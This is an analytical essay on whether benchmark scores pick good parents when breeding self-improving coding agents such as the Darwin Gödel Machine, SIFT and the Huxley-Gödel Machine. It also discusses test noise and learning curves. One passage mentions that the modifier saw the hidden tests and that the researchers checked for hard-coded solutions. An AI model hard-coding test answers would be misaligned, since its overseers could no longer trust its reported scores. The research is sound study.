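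The checker must be fast, even if solving the problem is slow. For example, finding a factor of 9797 takes some work, but anyone can confirm with one division that 97 is a factor. Smith argues that without a quick check, the experimenter may be unable to produce the scores or to justify them to a sceptic.

The generator needs random bits because a program could otherwise learn to predict it. Smith proves that if a deterministic generator also produces the answers, a program can search all possible generators for one that matches everything seen so far. After enough problems, it will have found a generator that keeps matching and will answer perfectly from then on. But randomness alone doesn't make a test good. In another of Smith's examples, programs must predict N future coin tosses in round N. Any program's expected total score is at most 1, however long the test continues, so the score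 can't be used to distinguish good programs from bad ones.

Smith's main theorem concerns a program that can, in the long run, match any competitor on every test of this kind. This program tries all possible programs, checks how each would have done on past problems, and answers new problems with the best one found so far. In the limit, blind search can therefore score as high as any intelligent design method, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the competitor's code.

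Smith has a good argument that a nearly perfect score would carry over to program design. A program that could answer every quickly checkable question as well as possible could also find an algorithm for a given task, along with a proof of fewer than 200 pages that the algorithm works. But programs in a breeding population are far from perfect. They can answer some kinds of question and fail on others, so a good score may come from questions unrelated to design.

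### High scores without design ability

At least one program has already done quite well on standard human IQ tests with no means of designing another program, let alone a better version of itself. In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have a special set of intelligence tests developed for a computer and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that someone already had. They were referring to the program in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), an elementary program that answered test questions with only about 960 lines of code and was far smaller than Deep Blue.

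IQ tests predict people's other achievements, including performance in mentally demanding work, because the abilities that help with the test questions tend to go together with abilities that are useful elsewhere. This correlation was found in people and may not hold in a population of programs, because the code that answers test questions may have no connection with anything else a program does. The breeder therefore has to measure the correlation again in that population.

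ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work, is a current attempt to measure more general intelligence. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. But a system's score depends on its harness as well as its language model, so a high-scoring system may not be a good parent. If people designed the harness, a high score does not show that the system could have designed it. A bred program may also have inherited a good harness from its parent.

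### Coding benchmarks and the shared-skill argument

Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Someone breeding self-improving programs can avoid part of this problem, because one skill matters more than the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on this.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a coding agent is itself a repository of code, so improving it means editing a repository according to a plan. A coding benchmark also gives the agent a repository and an instruction, and checks the edit. So an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing itself. They think the tasks in earlier self-modifying systems did not always match the skills that self-improvement needs. In DGM, the two kinds of task even share a format, because each plan for a self-modification is written as a GitHub issue (a description of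 a bug or a missing feature), and SWE-bench consists of real GitHub issues.

SWE-bench also meets most of Smith's requirements. Each GitHub issue serves as a problem, the hidden tests are the secret data, and running the tests checks the solution quickly. However, SWE-bench lacks a generator and reuses a fixed set of problems. For most of DGM's agents, that set contained at most 60 tasks, 35 of them from the web framework Django and 25 from Sphinx, a program that produces software documentation.

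The paper calls the link between benchmark scores and self-improvement an assumption. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, presents it as a finding in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, saying the results show that an agent that does better on coding challenges "has also gotten better at improving itself". The experiments provide some evidence for this, but less than that sentence suggests.

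### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

DGM starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment) and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files and can change an existing file only by overwriting all of it. DGM produces 80 new agents by changing the code around the language model, which stays the same throughout.

To produce a child, DGM first picks a parent. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent implements this proposal in a copy of its own code, and DGM tests the resulting child on the benchmark. If the child runs and can still edit code, DGM permanently adds it to an *archive* of possible parents, even if it scores worse than its parent.

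The rule for picking parents combines an agent's score with the number of children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Some examples show how the rule works:

| Score | Working children | Weight |
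|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.045 |

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks is over ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children yet. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, it is slightly less likely to be selected than the weaker agent with none. Every agent in the archive has some chance of selection unless it has a perfect score.

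DGM's selection rule counts an agent's children but ignores how good they are. An agent whose four children all improved on it has the same weight as an agent with the same score whose four children all got worse. Good children still help the lineage, because they enter the archive with high scores of their own. But when DGM weights the parent, it relies entirely on the assumption that the parent's own score reflects its ability to produce better children.

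On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which includes tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were to the agents' tools, such as adding the ability to view selected lines and to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Others were to the workflow, such as making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best.

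Such gains could come from tricks that only work on one benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents on a different benchmark and with a different language model. The agent that DGM evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. Changing the language model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. On Polyglot, with the same model, the evolved agent scored 36.8% and the starting agent 35.6%.

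The results on SWE-bench suggest DGM found improvements that help with coding in general. That supports part of the shared-skill argument, since an improvement that helps on an unfamiliar benchmark may well help when the agent edits its own code. But on another benchmark the agent is still carrying out someone else's instruction, and the score doesn't measure the quality of the agent's children.

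### What happens without self-improvement or an archive

Zhang and colleagues tested DGM's components with ablations, which are versions of a system with one part removed. The first removed self-modification, so the starting agent wrote all the children, although it could still build on the code of any agent in the archive. The second removed the archive, and the latest working agent always became the next parent. A third version, DGM Greedy, kept the archive but always picked the top scorer as the parent.

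| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (test subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes all children | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version in which the starting agent writes all the new agents provides the control that was missing from the 2007 experiment. Letting the bred agents modify themselves added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, which should not have happened if they were no better than the starting agent at making improvements. More direct evidence comes from the number of new agents that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, 41 of 80 (51.3%) could do so with self-modification, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the starting agent made all the changes. This is probably because the bred agents had better editing tools, whereas the starting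 agent had to rewrite whole files.

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ablations scored well below that range on Polyglot, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap there, but how much results vary between runs on SWE-bench is unknown. The comparisons also gave each version the same number of iterations but different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000.

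Even if the difference is real, it shows only that the bred agents were better modifiers than the starting agent. A breeder needs to know whether the score can identify the better modifiers among the bred agents. Suppose all agents scoring above 30% have a new editing tool, and this tool is the only reason they make better changes. They would then be much better modifiers than the starting agent, but one scoring 50% would be no better at modifying itself than one scoring 35%. Selecting the higher scorer would still give its descendants a higher starting level, but it would not favour agents that are better at improving themselves.

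The version without an archive resembles the simplest case in Harris's model, a line of descent without branches. It discards agents that can no longer edit code but otherwise involves no selection, so nearly all change has to come from how parents modify their children. It gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, so self-modification needed selection to make much progress in this experiment. The result does not show whether selection helped by finding good improvers or by preserving good code for children to start from.

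DGM Greedy, which always picks the top scorer as the parent, is the harshest test of the score as a guide to choosing parents. It did about as badly as letting the starting agent write all the children, when it should have done very well if the top scorer were always the best improver. The line that led to DGM's best agent on SWE-bench also includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. Another explanation for the greedy version's result is that all its children come from the current top scorer, so the search may get stuck even if the score is a fairly good guide.

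Zhang and colleagues designed DGM Greedy to replicate the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison presented in 2025. In SICA, too, a single agent both solves coding problems and edits its own code, and the best version so far makes the next change. SICA therefore depends on the same shared-skill argument, but the score matters more because only the best agent produces children. The table includes DGM Greedy rather than SICA itself, so it doesn't show how SICA would have performed under the same conditions.

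### What self-modification needs beyond repairing a bug

The shared-skill argument is strongest for carrying out a change. An agent has to find the relevant files, understand how they fit together, edit them correctly and check the result, whether the code belongs to Django or to the agent itself. SWE-bench matches this work more closely than Polyglot does, because its tasks may require edits to several Python files, while a Polyglot task mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in one file.

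But self-improvement also requires deciding what to change. A benchmark task comes with a description of what is wrong, whereas an agent improving itself must work out which of its weaknesses matters most and what might fix it. In DGM, o1 makes this decision. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent decide instead. Because o1 decides, DGM's results are evidence about how well agents implement improvements, not about how well they think of them. o1 also sees the failed task's hidden tests, which Smith's scheme would keep secret from the program under test. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the agents' changes by hand and found no sign that the agents had hard-coded solutions.

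This division of labour affects whether the highest-scoring agent is the best parent. Suppose agent A implements 80% of its ideas correctly but only 10% of its ideas are good, while agent B implements 50% correctly and 30% of its ideas are good. If the quality of an idea doesn't affect the chance of implementing it correctly, A succeeds in 8% of its attempts to improve itself and B in 15%. A coding benchmark would still rank A first, because it supplies the instructions. If o1 supplies the ideas for both agents, their ideas are equally good on average, and A is the better choice. The shared-skill argument may therefore hold within DGM but fail for a seed AI that has to choose its own improvements.

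Self-modification also requires some understanding of the language model that will use the changed code. A conventional program calls a function whenever its code says so, but an agent's language model chooses whether to call a tool. A new tool can work perfectly and still be useless because the model doesn't call it or misreads its description. In its instructions to o1, DGM mentions that the agent readily recognises common tools but may need explicit directions for complex ones. Fixing a bug in Django rarely requires such knowledge.

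Judging success is also harder. A few tests can usually show whether a bug is fixed. A change to an agent may help with some tasks and hurt with others, and luck affects the result of each task, so the change's value appears only in an average over many tasks. An agent may be excellent at making one failing test pass but poor at judging such changes.

The consequences of an error differ too. An agent that fails a benchmark task loses one point and starts afresh on the next, but one that damages its own ability to edit code ends its line of descent, as happened with almost half of DGM's children on SWE-bench. Less obvious damage can last longer, because a child may score well but have such tangled code that its descendants find it hard to modify. The benchmark would not penalise this, because it tests only the agent's edits to other repositories.

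Some changes can also raise an agent's benchmark score without making it better at modifying itself. An agent might learn habits that help with Django and Sphinx but not with its own code. Making several attempts and picking the best raises the score, but it produces better children only if the agent does the same when it modifies itself.

How much these differences matter depends partly on the fixed language model. Both kinds of task rely mostly on the model's reasoning, so a better model would probably improve performance on both. But every agent in a DGM run uses the same model, so any correlation within the archive between score and ability to make improvements has to come from differences in the harness, and a change to the harness can easily help with one task and not the other. A high correlation across different language models would therefore be poor evidence that the score can be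 used to pick the best parent among agents that share a model.

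## Short tests and long-run performance

Anyone breeding programs has to test every candidate, so the test must be cheap, even if it measures exactly the right skill. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Shortening a test saves money, but a short test covers only the start of a program's performance, and luck affects the score more. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't show how the program will perform later.

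The Seed AI blog's author wanted to measure performance in the limit. *A fitness test of a fitness test* (2007) compares this to "Big O", the notation programmers use for how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. Suppose a quick test uses ten items. An algorithm that needs n² steps for n items finishes in 100 steps, while one that needs 1,000·n steps takes 10,000. Beyond 1,000 items, the second algorithm is faster, and its lead grows with the number of items.

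### Curves that cross

The same can happen with programs that learn. Suppose program A's score after t hours is 50(1 − e^(−t)) and program B's is 90(1 − e^(−t/10)). A approaches its ceiling ten times as fast, but its ceiling is 50 and B's is 90.

| Hours | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 9 |
| 3 | 48 | 23 |
| 7 | 50 | 45 |
| 15 | 50 | 70 |
| 30 | 50 | 86 |

A is far ahead of B after one hour, but B overtakes it shortly after the eighth. Repeating the one-hour test a hundred times would only make the breeder more confident in choosing A, the worse program over longer runs.

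If t counts generations instead of hours, the curves describe lines of descent, like the slow starter in Harris's model. Most of the evidence on crossing curves comes from ordinary machine learning, where the horizontal axis is the amount of training data or training time. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that researchers have studied such crossings since the 1970s. The evidence it considers perhaps the most convincing shows crossings in 15 of 36 cases, but it also cites papers that suggest learning curves do not cross. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 scores significantly higher than another, MobileNetV2, after training on 24 images and significantly lower after training on 240.

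### When an early rank predicts a late one

Successive halving is a standard way to reduce the number of long tests. All candidates run for a short time, the worst half are dropped, the rest run for longer, and this continues until one remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies it to choosing the settings of a learning algorithm.

Suppose a breeder starts with 16 programs and runs them for one hour. The best eight then run for two more hours, the best four of those for four more hours, and the best two of those for eight more hours. Each round takes 16 program-hours, for a total of 64, whereas running all 16 programs for 15 hours would take 240. But if eight of the programs follow curve A and eight follow curve B, the first cut removes every program that follows curve B.

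*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that successive halving therefore needs candidates to keep roughly the same order as the tests get longer. In a direct check in *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best learning algorithm when the algorithms' curves rarely crossed. It did so less often when the curves crossed frequently, probably because early cuts removed algorithms that would have ended up best.

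The length of the short test relative to the full one also matters. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) compared neural networks' errors after different training times. The rankings agreed closely between neighbouring training times, but errors after 400 seconds had no correlation with errors after three hours, which is 27 times as long. The search had already concentrated on good networks, and according to the paper, including worse ones would probably raise the correlation. An early test may therefore be able to eliminate bad candidates even if it can't rank the good ones.

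*PriorBand* (2023) counts a benchmark as having a high correlation if the ranking at 10% of the full budget has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with the final ranking. A Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. A breeder could check for this level of correlation by running a few dozen programs to the end before relying on short tests for the rest.

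A breeder who doesn't know the correlation can hedge by varying the length of the tests. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times, with starting points that range from many candidates and short tests to few candidates and long tests. In the example above, a run that started with four programs and tested them for twelve hours would keep any Bs among them.

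How fast a program is improving gives information that its current score doesn't. *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation* (2021) assumes that a learner's progress never speeds up, so extending its latest slope in a straight line gives the highest score it could still reach. Suppose a breeder already has a program that scores 60 at hour 20. In its fifth hour, program A rises from 49.1 to 49.7, which under this assumption is too slow to reach 60 by hour 20. Program B rises from 29.7 to 35.4, fast enough that it could pass 60. The breeder can discard A and should keep B, even though A leads by 14 points. If the method never stops a test early, it takes at most twice as long as ordinary cross-validation, which tests a learner on several splits of the data.

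The assumption held for the large majority of learning curves analysed in the paper. But people build seed AIs hoping that progress will speed up. A straight-line limit would rule out the slow starter in Harris's model just before its progress sped up.

*Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) trains a neural network to predict from partial learning curves which of two models will end up performing better. The method doesn't assume a fixed shape for the curves, but it needs complete curves for training. For self-improving programs, a complete curve may be a whole line of descent, which the breeder wanted to avoid running.

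### Luck in the score

Even if no curves cross, a short test can rank candidates wrongly by chance. Suppose an agent would solve half of all possible coding tasks. The standard error of its pass rate on a random sample of n tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), which is 16 percentage points for 10 tasks and 6.5 for 60.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of this error. Sampling noise arises because the test contains only some of the possible tasks, and rerun noise arises because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 10% chance of solving each hard one. On a 60-task test, the standard deviation of the score is 3.9 percentage points from rerun noise, 5.2 from sampling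 noise, and 6.5 from both combined. Averaging many runs of the same 60 tasks removes the rerun noise but leaves the sampling noise.

Giving all candidates the same tasks reduces sampling noise in their ranking but doesn't remove it. An agent that happens to be good at the chosen tasks still looks better than it is, and repeating the test won't correct this.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports how much agents' scores varied between repeated runs, based on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so with the same noise per task, the standard deviation on a 60-task test would exceed 4.3 points.

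How harmful this is depends on how much candidates really differ. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) estimated this from DGM's public logs. On the SWE-bench tasks that parent and child had both taken, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. DGM tested each agent only once, so this figure includes luck. In the run without an archive, where scores hardly rose, the standard deviation was 3.3 points. If the edits in that run had no effect, the 3.3 points are all luck. Assuming the same amount of luck in the main run, the real differences between edits have a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points.

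This estimate may be too high, because the agents without an archive solved only about a fifth of the tasks, and rerun noise is low on tasks that an agent almost always fails. If a 60-task score in the main run had 4.3 points of rerun noise, as the figure from Bjarnason and colleagues would suggest, the real spread would be about 3.8 points.

Luck also lowers any correlation that researchers calculate from the scores. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting differences between programs. With a true spread of 6.4 points and a pass rate near 50%, reliability is about 0.14 for 10 random tasks and 0.50 for 60. The effect on a correlation is

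observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between programs' scores and the quality of their descendants is 0.6. Even with a perfect measure of the descendants' quality, the expected observed correlation is only 0.23 with a 10-task test and 0.42 with a 60-task test. If that measure has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlations fall to 0.16 and 0.30. An experiment with short tests can therefore show a weak correlation even when the true one is strong.

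Luck in the score hurts the breeder more than luck in the measure of the descendants, because it leads the breeder to pick bad parents. Luck in measuring the descendants only makes the test look less useful than it is.

### Many short tests or a few long ones

Suppose a breeder is limited to 600 task runs and wants to find the best of a group of new agents. Testing more agents allows stricter selection, but each agent then gets fewer runs, so its score depends more on luck. We can compare the options with the earlier formula, expected gain equals intensity times correlation times spread. The table assumes a true spread of 6.4 points, a pass rate near 50%, normally distributed scores and a separate random sample of tasks for each agent.

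| Agents | Tasks per agent | Intensity | Correlation of score with true score | Expected gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.87 | 0.57 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.54 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 120 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 6.1 |

The middle two options are about equally good, so the exact split matters little if the breeder avoids the extremes. Longer tests are more valuable when agents differ less. With a true spread of 3.8 points, testing ten agents on 60 tasks each is the best of these options and gains 3.0 points, while testing 60 agents on 10 tasks each gains only 2.1.

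The gains in the table are gains in score, which are not necessarily gains in improving ability. If improving ability is uncorrelated with the true score, the expected gain in improving ability is zero in every row, and a larger budget for the same test wouldn't increase it.

### Testing in stages

DGM saves money by giving weak agents shorter tests. On SWE-bench, every new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then gets another 140.

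Testing all 80 of DGM's new agents on 60 tasks, at $350 per agent, would have cost $28,000. Stopping after ten tasks, at about $58 per agent, for the 39 that could no longer edit code reduces this to about $16,600, if broken agents cost as much per task as working ones. Stopping early sacrifices almost no accuracy, because an agent that can't edit code can't become a parent. The extra 140 tasks for the leaders are also worth the money, since a lucky top scorer would otherwise become a parent often.

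Ending an agent's evaluation early because of a low score is riskier. On Polyglot, DGM gives an agent the larger test only if it solves at least five of the first ten tasks. If those ten were a random sample, an agent that solves 50% of all tasks would miss this cutoff 38% of the time. DGM would still keep that agent in its archive, but with a score based on only ten tasks.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) uses a similar rule with a harsher consequence. An agent must solve at least four of the first ten tasks to continue, and tasks it never attempts count as failures. An agent that solves only three therefore scores 3 out of 60, or 5%. An agent that would solve 30% of all the tasks has about a 65% chance of solving fewer than four of the first ten. If the three best agents average 30%, a recorded score of 5% makes that agent less than one-sixth as likely to become a parent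 as its true score of 30% would.

Neither rule accounts for later generations. Zhang and colleagues call the 40% threshold on SWE-bench a heuristic. They based it on the noise in preliminary runs, not on a record of which agents later had good descendants.

### Letting a language model judge the code

Comparing agents by reading their code takes less compute than running them. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, built a system called SIFT on top of DGM. SIFT first tests each new agent on a few easy tasks to filter out broken agents. A language model then compares the new agent's source code with that of up to ten strong agents from the archive and picks the better agent in each pair. The model's input includes no benchmark tasks or results.

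SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. Each agent has a strength θ, and agent i beats agent j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. When choosing parents, it then favours agents that rank high in both strength and benchmark accuracy and have not been chosen often. Until an agent's benchmark result arrives, SIFT uses its parent's accuracy, so the agent can already be chosen as a parent.

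A judge comparison costs $0.044, so ten cost $0.44, compared with $6.00 for a 50-task Polyglot test. SIFT still runs benchmark tests, but the search can continue without waiting for them. With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 new agents, while DGM reached 30.7% with 80. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. SIFT used a newer model to write the modifications, which may explain part of the difference from DGM. A version of SIFT without a judge scored 29.8%, which suggests that the judge helped, though a difference of about five points between single runs is weak evidence.

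The judge is less accurate than a long test. Across 50 agents from one Polyglot run, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with benchmark accuracy when it read complete source files. If the quantities behind these ranks are jointly normal, it put about three in four pairs in the right order. When it read only the original agent and the later edits, the correlation was 0.40.

A short benchmark test can do worse. Fu and colleagues also ran SIFT on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. They then tested selected agents three times on each of the 89 tasks.

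| Agent | Score in the search (50 tasks) | Average of three full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 36% | 36.7% |
| Top scorer in the same search | 38% | 28.1% |
| Top scorer in a search without a judge | 38% | 29.2% |

Both top scorers had gained ten points during the search and lost all of it when retested. Luck can easily produce a five-task lead when a search picks the best of up to 30 agents. The search's stricter time limits may also explain part of the drop. The judge had found a reason in one top scorer's code, where the main improvement, a routine for checking solutions, was switched off by default.

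A weaker judge ranked the agents almost as well overall as the stronger one, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.72. But among the five agents it ranked highest, it put only half of the pairs in the right order, which is chance level, while the stronger judge got them all right. Selection that keeps only a few parents depends on ranking the top agents accurately.

All of these checks compare the judge's ranking with the agents' own scores. The only evidence about later generations is one line of descent in a Polyglot run. The judge ranked one agent first although several others had higher accuracy, and that agent then produced a child that scored 42%, the highest in the run. A judge that reads an agent's code might at least notice when the code is too tangled for descendants to modify. To test this, Fu and colleagues would have to compare the judge's rankings with the quality of the agents'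 children.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Xie and colleagues try to improve children before testing them. They start from HyperAgents, a successor to DGM in which one editable program contains both an agent that solves tasks and an agent that writes modifications. They add a forecasting program, which uses a language model to predict how a proposed edit will change the result on each task. If the predicted overall score, corrected for the forecaster's past bias, is below the parent's score, the system shows the modifying agent the forecast and lets it revise its edit once. The system then tests the child whatever the forecast, so forecasting does not reduce the number of tests.

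The modifying agent also rewrites the forecaster every five generations, using past edits and their results. The new version is tested against the current one over the next five generations before it can be adopted. The main criterion is the Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. For example, predicting a 70% chance of success gives a loss of 0.09 if the agent solves the task and 0.49 if it fails. On Polyglot, the new version had a lower loss in 19 of 28 comparisons.

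Xie and colleagues measure the speed of improvement by averaging the best score so far over all generations. After 40 generations on Polyglot, the median of this average over five runs was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without, an advantage of 46%. But forecasts and revisions also use computation, and with equal token budgets for modification and testing, the advantage was only 10.9%. On 166 tasks not used in the search, the selected agents beat the starting agent by a median of 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without.

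A wrong forecast can't remove a good agent from the search, because every child still gets a test, but it can trigger an unnecessary revision that may spoil a good edit. Edits that help only later are particularly at risk, because the forecaster predicts only the next child's score. An accurate forecast of either of the two score drops in the lineage of DGM's best agent on SWE-bench would have prompted a revision. Xie and colleagues leave it to future work to identify sequences of edits whose early steps bring little gain but allow larger improvements in later generations.

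## How well scores have predicted descendants

A finished search leaves a record of which program wrote which and how each scored. Researchers can use this record to check whether high-scoring programs had better descendants than low-scoring ones. The answer depends a good deal on how they define "better".

### A program's clade and its best member

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) borrow the term *clade* from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals are a clade, and primates are a smaller clade within it. In a search, a program's clade is the program, its children, their children and so on.

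A program's *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected quality of the best program that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)], over every a′ in the clade of a in the final tree

- a is the program, and T is the tree of all programs that the search has produced so far.
- U(a′) is the share of tasks that program a′ solves.
- E is the average over all the ways the search might continue after a writes the next child.

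This version assumes that the experimenter can identify the best program at the end. If the final choice relies on noisy scores, the quality of the chosen program replaces the maximum.

Wang and colleagues chose this target because of its link to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. They assume that only the final program counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget. Under these assumptions, someone who knew the true CMP of every parent and child could accept and reject exactly the changes that a Gödel machine would. The proof is short because in this setting a program's CMP is the expected final result of continuing from that program.

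CMP reflects what a program has already achieved as well as its ability to improve, and it depends on how much of the budget remains. If a program solves 30% of the tasks and its line gains 3 percentage points per generation, its CMP is 45% with five generations left and 60% with ten. A program that solves 50% and can't improve has a CMP of 50% in both cases. Harris's lineage exponent isn't affected by such head starts because it covers an unlimited number of generations. CMP also depends on the rule that picks parents. If the rule seldom picks a program that is good at improving, that program's clade stays small and may never contain a high-scoring program.

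### Scores against best descendants

Nobody can observe an average over possible futures, so Wang and colleagues calculate an *empirical CMP* from the finished tree. It is the highest average score among a program's descendants, excluding the program itself because otherwise its own score would help to predict itself.

They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) with a limit of 800 task runs each, using 60 SWE-bench tasks in one experiment and Polyglot in the other. Then they correlated each agent's own score with its empirical CMP:

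| Search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents that attempted more tasks. SICA tests every agent on the whole set, so weighting doesn't change its figures. Weighting makes a large difference for DGM on SWE-bench, so that result depends on how one treats agents with only a few task runs.

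Both rows show the correlation between an agent's score and the score of its best descendant, but the trees grew under different rules. SICA has the higher weighted correlation on SWE-bench and the lower one on Polyglot, so there is no reason to think that scores are more informative in one system than in the other. All the correlations are positive but fairly low, which Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between performance and metaproductivity. In their own system, an estimate that pools the scores of an agent's descendants had higher weighted correlations, 0.778 and 0.626.

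The correlations are surprisingly low given that children inherit most of their code. If the gain from an agent to its best descendant were independent of the agent's score and varied as widely as the scores do, inherited level alone would produce a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. For the correlation to be as low as 0.285, either the gains must vary 3.4 times as widely as the scores, or high scorers must gain less than low scorers. High scorers probably did gain less, partly because of how a search tree grows.

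### How the tree distorts the correlation

Suppose a starting agent scores 20 and has two children, A with a score of 30 and B with a score of 25. A's only child scores 35, and B's only child scores 28.

| Agent | Own score | Best descendant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20 | 35 |
| A | 30 | 35 |
| B | 25 | 28 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, yet a breeder choosing between A and B by score would have chosen correctly. The starting agent lowers the correlation because it has the lowest score but is the ancestor of every other agent, including the best one. The same thing happens in real runs. In Wang and colleagues' DGM run on SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 40% of the tasks, and the agent that the search finally selected, which solved 53.3%, was necessarily one of its descendants. More generally, early agents tend to score lower than late ones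 but have more time to accumulate descendants. This lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to how good each agent is at making improvements.

Another distortion works in the opposite direction. An agent's empirical CMP is the highest score among its descendants, so it is usually higher when there are more of them. Suppose all descendants of all agents draw their scores from one normal distribution with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. An agent's expected empirical CMP is then 40 with one descendant, 45.8 with five and 49.3 with twenty. DGM and SICA both favour high scorers as parents, so among agents of the same age, those with higher scores tend to have more descendants. They would therefore tend to have a higher empirical CMP even if their descendants were no better on average than those of other agents.

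The search also determined which agents had descendants. The formula gives no value for an agent that never had a child, so the calculation leaves such agents out. Some of them may have been excellent improvers that the search did not select because their scores were low.

The agents are also not independent data points. All ancestors of the best agent have the same empirical CMP, because that agent is the best in each of their clades. A long lineage can therefore add many agents to the correlation but little more information than one of them would.

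Wang and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the number of agents behind each correlation, but the test budgets allow a rough estimate of the number of agents. SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 task runs. At 60 tasks per agent, that is about six agents, at most five of which can have had descendants. If those five were independent, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.444 would run from −0.72 to 0.95, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. DGM tests an agent on at least 10 tasks and usually no more than 60, so 800 task runs would cover roughly 13 to 80 agents. For a correlation of 0.285, the interval excludes zero only with about 48 or more independent agents.

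Random variation in the scores also makes the correlations look weaker than they are. With 60-task tests, a true correlation of 0.6 can appear as about 0.3, as calculated earlier.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used different language models for self-modification and testing. In the SWE-bench run, agents used GPT-5 to write their children and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to take the test. In the Polyglot run, they used a larger and a smaller version of Qwen3-Coder in the same way. If an agent's harness helps the smaller model more than the larger one, the agent's score will overstate how well it edits.

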